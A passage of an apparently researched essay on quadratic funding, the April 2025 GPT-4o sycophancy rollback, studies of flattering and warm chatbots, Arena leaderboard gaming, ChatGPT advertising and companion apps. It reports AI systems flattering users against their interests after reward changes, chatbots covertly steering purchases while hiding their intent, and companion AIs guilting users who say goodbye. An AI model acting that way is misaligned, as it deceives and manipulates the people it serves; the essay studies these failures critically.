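
The closest thing to a public-sector trial of quadratic funding is a pilot by the innovation office of UNICEF, the UN children's agency. Gitcoin's *Case Studies* describes it as a round for digital public goods that reached more than 15,500 donors. That is about twelve times as many as took part in the two main rounds of October 2025, so the method can attract many donors when a well-known institution backs it.

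Governments have made more use of quadratic voting, an older, related method that Weyl also helped develop. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting n votes for something uses n² credits. With 100 credits, she can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four issues. This lets her express how much she cares about an issue, but each extra vote on it uses more credits than the last. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank bills competing for money in the state budget, and a bill on equal pay came top. Legislators can't easily open fake accounts, and they all get the same number of credits, so their vote avoided two of the worst problems with quadratic funding.

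The experimental evidence is also mainly about voting. Cheng and colleagues (2021) reported two randomised online experiments in which some people answered a survey by quadratic voting and others used an ordinary rating scale. When people had enough credits, quadratic votes matched their choices with real consequences, such as donations, better than ratings did. A plausible reason is that a budget stops people from calling everything very important, as they can on a rating scale. Summer of Protocols' *Plurality in Practice* notes that the newer versions, which take account of voters' identities and ties, have had little experimental testing.

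Proposals to apply these rules to AI have made little progress. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) suggests using the group discount for public decisions about AI alignment. A reply to Gitcoin's June 2026 announcement proposed quadratic funding for people worried about losing work to AI. A large AI company could sponsor a round for the open-source tools it depends on, but it would have to accept the public's choices, including projects it thought useless.

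### Considered gifts and impulsive ones

Quadratic funding addresses free riding, which is part of the externality gap. It gives people a reason to support something that mostly benefits others, without relying on their generosity. It does less about harm to others. If 100 people each give $1 to a website that spreads rumours about a local family, the website gets $10,000 even if the family objects. Buterin and colleagues consider letting people give against a project, with the square roots of their contributions subtracted from the sum before it is squared. Forty opponents giving $1 each would cut the website's funding to $3,600. But a majority could use the same power to defund a minority's newspaper, and Buterin and colleagues leave open whether the option is worth having.

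The formula treats considered and impulsive gifts alike. If a project already has 100 gifts of $1, one more raises its full funding by $201, whether the donor spent a weekend testing the software or just clicked on a friend's link. If the careful donor gives $4 instead to show her conviction, she adds $404, so she pays four times as much for about twice the influence. Gitcoin used to remind applicants that 50 supporters giving $2 each would attract far more than one giving $100. That is good advice under the formula, and it encourages projects to collect small gifts from people who have hardly thought about the work.

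False beliefs also affect which projects get funded, since a donor who misjudges what a project will achieve directs as much money as one who judges it correctly. Repeated funding rounds help a little. One manager interviewed by Miller and colleagues said that a noisy project can win once or twice, but loses support when people see it hasn't delivered. Gitcoin's payments for completed work help more, because the people deciding can look at what was built.

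Gitcoin's newest project, which it began building in 2026, is an app for people who say they want to meet their neighbours and spend less time online but don't act on it. When a user opens Amazon, the app can suggest a local shop that stocks what she needs. When she opens Facebook looking for something to do, it can show who is gathering nearby that evening. Gitcoin plans to judge the app by verified real-world actions. In its budget request, Gitcoin assumes that people stay online largely because local information is scattered and out of date. If they stay because the feed is hard to leave, better event listings may not change much.

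## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Gitcoin plans to judge its app by what people do after they close it. Companies that sell AI assistants can far more easily measure whether users liked an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI gave this measure more influence over ChatGPT and had to withdraw the update within days. The updated version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

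OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts. It admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and gave most of the details on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### Adding thumbs-up to the reward

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. To update the model, OpenAI first trained it on examples of ideal answers, then used reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combined several such scores, called reward signals, and gave each a weight. The signals measured things like whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it.

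The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on her business plan, which has a serious flaw. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal, but its predicted chance of a thumbs-up is only 0.5. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on thumbs-up. If the total is the main reward plus the thumbs-up prediction multiplied by its weight, the two answers compare as follows:

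| Weight on thumbs-up | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Frank |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 | Flattering |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | Flattering |

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once the weight on thumbs-up exceeds 0.5. A company could also pass that threshold in two steps that each look harmless. With a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still scores higher. If a second change favours agreeable answers just as strongly, the combined effect is the same as a weight of 0.6, and the flattering answer scores higher.

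A social media feed does the same arithmetic when it adds predicted survey answers to its ranking score, but a mistake in the weight has wider effects in training. A feed can only reorder posts that people have already written, while training changes how the model writes, so even people who never press either button get the flattering answers.

OpenAI had relied on users' immediate preferences before it added the thumbs-up signal. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did not do much better on the company's internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using the method despite warnings from some staff that overusing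 it could make the model unsafe.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that one of several candidate versions, called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

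These tests were badly suited to catching the fault because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. An answer that pleases people at the time scores well in both training and testing.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off. One member said it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praise the user. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy.

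OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although Fortune pointed out that the company's published rules for the model already said the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the unease of a few colleagues, and it relied on the numbers and released the update.

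OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

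OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even when user tests look good, and to including sycophancy tests in its reviews. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. In effect, the considered judgment of experienced testers can now override what users seem to like. Outsiders can't check how often this happens, and a company under commercial pressure will find it hard to hold back a version that its users prefer.

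### Advice that people like and act on

The incident suggests that people reward flattery, but not that flattery harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both claims in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which they first released in October 2025 and published in *Science* the following March.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done. For one set of prompts, they chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

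Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects on people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that did one or the other. Participants answered the main questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Compared with disapproval, approval changed their answers as follows:

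| | Imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −21% to −28% | −10% |

People who received approval from the model rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described the flattering model as fair or objective, so they did not discount its praise. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

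All three gaps between what people choose and what they endorse on reflection appear here. Being told they were right pleases users in the moment. They falsely believe the chatbot's verdict is impartial. And part of the harm falls on a friend or relative who doesn't get an apology and had no say in which chatbot the user consulted.

The size of the harm is less certain. Cheng and colleagues compared approving models only with disapproving ones, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. In the third experiment nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who became more confident may have been correct. The researchers also measured people's intentions immediately after a single conversation, and some participants may have apologised the next day anyway.

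Two simple remedies did not help. Flattery influenced people's judgment of the quarrel about equally whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. Whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI system also made no clear difference, even though they trusted the AI system less.

### Liking less and wanting more

A single conversation can't show whether people keep enjoying a flattering or friendly assistant. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,028 British adults who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

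The researchers wanted to vary a model's friendliness precisely, so they altered its internal calculations instead of giving it written instructions. The model represents text as numbers, and they found a direction in those numbers that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of it, they produced five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available model from Meta. The warmest made jokes, professed feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each participant talked to only one version.

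Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, because a person can keep seeking an experience that she enjoys less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking how engaging and likeable the model was after each conversation. For wanting, they asked how sad people felt when the conversations ended and whether they intended to seek AI companionship in future. The answers were on scales from 0 to 100, and the warm versions differed from the cold ones as follows:

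| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 points |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Helpful, whole month | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +6 points |

People gradually tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise, though, came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The warm versions did not measurably improve or damage people's emotional health or social lives.

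For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern that the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. Many people given cold versions also showed this pattern, so warmth did not cause all of these cases. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person developed the pattern. When the people given the warm version also talked about their feelings instead of politics, there was one more case for every 11 people.

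A company that trains its model on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm personality later. If it tracks return visits instead, it may mistake growing attachment for growing satisfaction. But participants in this trial talked to the model on a fixed schedule, so their intentions are weaker evidence than voluntary use would be. Warmth also differs from sycophancy, since a warm adviser can still tell people they are wrong.

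### Leaderboards that count votes

AI companies also compete for strangers' votes on Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site ranks models by these votes. Arena now earns money by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's annualised revenue had reached $100 million. In October 2026 investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

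A good position on the leaderboard brings a model publicity and customers, so the votes work as a market signal. They have much the same weakness as the thumbs-up button, because visitors usually vote before they can find out whether an answer is right. Arena found in its own data that very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Cheerful answers might also be better in other ways, so tone may not account for the whole difference. When Arena adjusted the ranking for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

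Surge AI gives an example from Arena's data in which a user wanted to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. One model's answer called this a thrilling challenge and included a plan with sample portfolios. It beat another model's answer, which said the goal was mathematically impossible. Surge AI runs a competing leaderboard and chose this case to support its argument, so the example doesn't show how often such answers win.

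Votes contain information about ability. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that the models voters preferred also tended to do well on standard tests, and that users' tastes differed mostly in style, such as tone, length and formatting. If the leading models become about equally able, style could determine more of the ranking.

Companies have also found ways to climb the leaderboard without improving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and found that Arena let a few large companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, and chance typically moved each version's score up or down by about 10 points, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average.

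Singh and colleagues also trained a model on data from Arena. When they raised Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of these researchers work for Cohere, an AI developer that had complained to Arena about how rarely its model appeared. Arena disputes several of their claims and says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

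### Slower signals in AI products

In its first post about the incident, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. By November 2025 it described its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a reason to doubt that inference, since people can want to return to something they like less than before.

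Some newer training signals reward flattery less. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, includes software that decides whether a question needs a quick answer or a slower one. OpenAI trains this software on users' preferences, on when they switch models, and on whether answers were correct. Correctness is a useful check because flattery can't make a wrong answer correct, but it can't be used to judge advice on personal questions, such as whether someone should apologise to her sister.

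Surge AI's leaderboard, Antidote, comes closer to measuring what people endorse. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts grade answers to questions from their own past, often after they have learned how things turned out. They judge which answer they would still be glad of a month later. This method deals well with false beliefs, because the experts check citations and run the code. But it is slow and expensive, and the experts' approval may not match what an ordinary user would endorse. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in persuading developers that quick votes are worthless.

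OpenAI has also let users set the model's manner in advance, by writing standing instructions or choosing a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Picking "candid" on a calm day is somewhat like setting a time limit on Instagram, because the user decides beforehand how she wants to be treated when she would rather hear praise. But few people use similar controls on social media, and those who most need frank advice may be the least likely to ask for it. ChatGPT now also suggests breaks during long sessions, which could help people who find it hard to stop.

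It is hard to tell how far these measures have reduced sycophancy. Researchers at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested are older than those now on sale. In October 2026 Arena added a ranking of how well models behave, with several OpenAI models near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. According to IT之家, the ranking covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. A model could do well on all three and still be sycophantic.

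### Whether the market corrected the fault

One could argue that the GPT-4o incident shows a market working well. Users noticed the flattery at once and mocked it in public, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, without a regulator or a lawsuit forcing it to. Facebook's engagement-based ranking lasted for years despite similar complaints. Flattery in a chatbot may be easier to notice than a bias in a feed, because the user can see what the model wrote. A company also has good reason to listen to complaints when its customers can switch to a rival in a minute.

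But the complaints came from the most vocal users, while the people in OpenAI's own test had preferred HH and returned to it more often. This may be partly because flattery looks absurd when it is addressed to someone else. A person reading a stranger's conversation about soggy cereal has nothing to gain from the compliment, and can judge it much as she might judge her own conversation a month later. Public ridicule may therefore have been a crude signal of what users would endorse on reflection. It depended on the flattery being funny enough to share, and people seldom publish conversations about private matters such as a failing marriage.

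OpenAI's correction was also incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to a version from late March, known as GG, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates, which included GG, made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, but they show that the more serious risk remained despite the public complaints.

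The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests why users might reject HH and accept GG. Participants found a moderately warm version most appealing and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the version they favoured. If flattery works in a similar way, a company that overdoes it will lose out to one that finds the most attractive amount, which could be well above the amount people would endorse.

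Later events fit this account. When OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o, Platformer reported that the backlash overshadowed a model that was clearly better at coding and writing. Some users felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back and did not retire it until February 2026. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day by then. Most people had evidently moved on, although 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still a large number of people.

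In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

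## Advertisements in ChatGPT and the rivals that refuse them

Extra daily users are worth more to a company that sells advertising, and OpenAI was about to start selling it. Altman had paused the company's work on ads on 2 December 2025 in an internal "code red" directive, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. Six weeks later, the company announced that ads were coming.

### From one country to 89

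On 16 January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of ads on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. The more expensive plans would stay free of ads. OpenAI also committed itself to five principles:

- Mission alignment: advertising is there to make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."
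- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
- Long-term value: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

The test began on 9 February with logged-in American adults. Labelled ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers. For example, someone asking about recipes might see an ad for grocery delivery. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept ads away from topics such as health and politics. People on the free plan could opt out of ads if they accepted fewer free messages a day. PPC Land reports that advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000.

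Within six weeks, the advertising business had more than 600 advertisers and was earning revenue at a pace of over $100 million a year, according to Reuters figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced a self-service tool for buying ads and let advertisers pay per click instead of per view. Ads spread to eight more countries by August and then across Europe. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. More than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

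OpenAI also introduced more ad formats. In September, its *Reimagining advertising with AI* described a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad starts a conversation with a business-sponsored AI agent. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) covers picture ads, announced in October, that appear while people wait for ChatGPT to generate an image.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised ad revenue at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the $3 billion figure may reflect a seasonal peak. In May, OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion in actual ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). If revenue grew fairly steadily between the reported figures,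 ads will bring in a little under $1 billion this year, well short of the 2026 target.

OpenAI's 2030 goal would require much more advertising revenue from each user. Three billion dollars a year is $2.50 for each of 1.2 billion weekly users. A hundred billion would be $83 each, or about $42 if the audience doubled. Some of the increase could come from higher ad prices or better matching of ads to users, but it is hard to see all of it coming from an occasional ad below an answer.

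### Arguments over who should pay

OpenAI mainly argues that ads give good AI to people who can't or won't pay for it. Serving free users is expensive, and ad revenue lets the company raise their usage limits. Anthropic mocked the plan in Super Bowl commercials in February. AIChief's *OpenAI COO expect an evolving ad strategy* reports that Altman replied by calling Anthropic "dishonest" and accusing it of selling an expensive product to "rich people". He added that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the United States.

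The argument is strong. For a student who can't spare $20 a month, a capable tutor with a grocery ad underneath is much better than no tutor. The experiments on Facebook also suggest that ads themselves don't bother people much. But OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion this year, so ads will account for less than 3%. Subscribers, business customers and investors have presumably been paying for most of the free service. The case for ads therefore depends on what they might fund later, when they would also have more influence over the product.

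A few days before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic pledged in *Claude is a space to think* that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. It gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads clearly separate from Claude's answers would reward the company for keeping people talking, although "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one".

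The pledge costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic gets most of its income from businesses and subscribers and has far fewer free users to support. The pledge is also not permanent, as Anthropic promises only to be open about its reasons if it has to "revisit this approach". It was still ruling out ads around the time of its stock market listing in November 2026, but Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that new shareholders and large financial commitments could make the pledge harder to keep.

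Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tried ads before OpenAI did, and began placing sponsored follow-up questions beside its answers in late 2024. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Perplexity was phasing ads out because executives feared ads would make users doubt the answers. Perplexity sells subscriptions to people who want reliable research, so it could lose revenue even if those doubts were unfounded. Such doubts would matter less to a company whose users mostly pay nothing.

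Google, by contrast, has moved toward putting ads in its assistant, Gemini. It already shows ads in the AI features of its search engine, but its executives denied in December 2025 and again in January 2026 that they planned to put any in Gemini (Search Engine Journal, *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for free and Go users*). By December 2026, Google DeepMind was advertising for an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that the system would use context from several messages, and that Google later changed the job title to make its purpose less explicit. Gemini had passed a billion monthly users by then, so if Google goes ahead, the two most popular assistants will both carry ads.

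### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, a co-inventor of quadratic funding, worked for two years at OpenAI on how it built and priced its models, and resigned the day the ad test began. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she does not think ads are bad in themselves, since models are expensive to run.

She explained her reasons in an essay for The New York Times, which also appeared in DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but worried that later ones would not, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It dropped the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had said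 would give users more control had made private information public.

Hitzig rejects the choice between ads and a service only for people who can afford it, and proposes three alternatives. One is a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI for valuable work at scale pay a surcharge that funds access for everyone else, much as telephone customers in the United States pay into a fund for rural and low-income households. Another is to accept ads but put the use of personal data under binding, independent oversight. She mentions German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. The last is to hand users' data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for them. The Swiss cooperative MIDATA already lets its members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health data.

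These proposals address different problems. A surcharge would remove the need for ads, but a company that imposed one alone would lose business customers to cheaper rivals, so the surcharge would probably have to be required by law or by an industry agreement. Independent oversight would leave the incentive in place but make it harder to act on. A data cooperative could refuse to let anyone use private conversations for ads, but it couldn't control whether the assistant tries to prolong those conversations.

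### How advertising could bend an assistant

Ads would change answers most crudely if a company sold places in them, so that someone asking about running shoes heard first about the brand that paid. OpenAI's principle of answer independence forbids this, but ads could also change answers without any such sale.

Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT about a squeaky office chair. One version of the model tells them which bolts to tighten, and 20 of them click on an ad for a new chair. Another version starts with how long office chairs usually last, and 60 of them click. At $2 a click, the first version earns $40 and the second earns $120. No one has told the model to sell chairs, and both answers may be accurate, but a team that chose between versions partly by revenue would still release the second, much as OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o because users in its tests preferred it.

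Answer independence rules this out as well, provided that OpenAI keeps advertising results away from the people and software that train its models and choose between them. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does. They could ask ChatGPT the same questions from accounts with and without ads, but paid plans often come with different models, which could also explain a difference in the answers.

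Companies can make money by moving conversations towards purchases. In August, OpenAI's marketing chief for business customers said that 20% of users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. Most users therefore come for something other than shopping.

Advertising could also reward longer conversations. At $60 per thousand views, a conversation with ten ads earns 60 cents and one with two ads earns 12. OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent, but that is only one measure of engagement. A company can keep that promise and still try to increase the number of messages or daily visits, and ChatGPT's staff already had a target for daily users before the ads were introduced. Hitzig describes the rule more narrowly, as a ban on optimising engagement "solely to generate more advertising revenue". On that reading, OpenAI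 could optimise engagement as long as it had any additional motive.

Newer ways of charging advertisers have weakened the link between the length of a conversation and the income from it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes, such as a purchase. A user who asks one question and buys a tent then brings in more ad revenue than one who chats all evening and buys nothing. That is an improvement if the aim is to avoid wasting people's time. But a sale doesn't show that the buyer is still glad of the tent a month later, and paying for sales gives everyone involved a stronger reason to persuade her to buy.

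The remaining danger is the use of private disclosures. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads*, Hitzig writes that users have created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", partly because they thought they were talking to something without an ulterior motive. A woman might tell a search engine that she wants a cheap sofa, but tell an assistant over several messages that she has just left her husband, is sleeping on a friend's floor and worries about being alone. Those details would help to choose a useful furniture ad, but also to identify when she is most likely to take out an expensive loan.

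OpenAI's privacy rule stops advertisers from reading users' messages, but OpenAI can still use those messages to choose ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what a user wants across several messages before an auction decides which ad appears. Users can limit this by switching off personalisation, and OpenAI says it assesses conversations to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. Such judgments are difficult in borderline cases. OpenAI has publicised results from WeightWatchers, one of its advertisers, although it bars ads near discussions of health. WeightWatchers ads might run only beside recipes, but a question about a low-calorie dinner can easily be a question about health.

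Since January, OpenAI has used more personal data to target ads and shown them to more people, without breaking any of the five principles. It originally said it would match ads to the current conversation, but by February it was also using past chats. The test covered only logged-in users, but by May American advertisers could also reach people who were logged out, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. Children without accounts are presumably harder to recognise. In August OpenAI said it would explore ways for businesses to reach people "in more native ways", and in advertising, "native" usually means that an ad resembles the material around it. These changes fit Hitzig's prediction of gradual change, but they are also consistent with what OpenAI had said it would do, since it had described its first formats as a starting point.

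### Whether people notice a sponsored answer

Experiments suggest that people are poor at spotting advertising in a chatbot's answers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its replies. Each of 179 participants used one version of it, with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Participants struggled to detect the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads higher. When they learned about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive.

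Thumbs-up ratings would therefore not protect users from hidden ads. A company that slipped ads into its answers and checked whether users liked the answers might conclude that it had improved the product. The participants' endorsed preferences appeared only once they knew the facts, so they lacked information, not self-control.

In a larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book from a large catalogue using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine gave sponsored books prominent placement, 22% of people chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 61% did. Most people did not notice the steering, and labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect.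 When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than one person in ten detected them.

Choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, and many people would be happy with any of several titles. They might resist more when choosing a mortgage, but they would know less about the products and have more reason to rely on advice.

Both studies tested advertising that OpenAI says it does not allow. A labelled box below an answer does not change the answer, and people can ignore it as they ignore ads in search results. The findings support keeping ads separate from answers, and they show how much a company could gain by mixing them. They also raise a question about Sponsored Agents, because a user who clicks on an ad knows that a business is behind it but then enters the kind of persuasive conversation in which labels did little to help.

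### What a subscription rewards

Anthropic and Perplexity rely on paying customers, which removes the advertiser's influence but not the problems that subscriptions have on social platforms. An AI company also spends money on every answer, which makes subscribers who have lost interest even more profitable. If a subscription costs $20 a month and each answer costs the company one cent, a subscriber who asks for 200 answers a month leaves it with $18. One who asks for 1,500 leaves it with $5, and the company has no reason to prolong either person's conversations.

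The calculation changes if heavy users stay longer. If the light user cancels after 5 months and the heavy user stays for 20, she has brought in $90 and he has brought in $100, although he was less profitable each month. The company then has a reason to encourage habitual use, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that people can grow attached to an assistant without liking it more.

Many business customers pay according to how much text a model processes instead of paying a flat fee. That gives the seller a reason to encourage use even when it achieves nothing. But businesses can compare the bill with the results more carefully than a lonely person using a chatbot can.

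Subscriptions also leave most people out. In February 2026 OpenAI reported about 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users, so fewer than 6% were paying. Someone has to fund a free version for the rest. Anthropic funds its free version with revenue from paying customers, a voluntary form of Hitzig's cross-subsidy, but it serves far fewer people. Even some paying ChatGPT users, those on the $8 Go plan, see ads. OpenAI now charges the people who object most to ads a fee to avoid them and shows ads to everyone else, the combination that worried Acemoglu and colleagues.

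### Companion apps

The clearest evidence that subscriptions are not enough comes from companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner. Many of them sell subscriptions, sometimes alongside ads or extra features. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that the companion replied with emotional manipulation 37% of the time. It might make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, ask if they wanted to see a selfie it had just taken, or ignore the goodbye altogether.

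The researchers then reproduced these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye as ordinary ones, partly because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. The reasons people stayed matter more for the question of endorsement. The researchers traced the extra activity to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, and found that some people stayed only to object.

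In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, these replies make leaving harder after the conversation has stopped being worth anything to the user. A farewell shows this unusually clearly because the user has just said what he wants to do. A company could use goodbyes as a reflective signal, without running a survey, by checking whether its product's replies discourage users from leaving.

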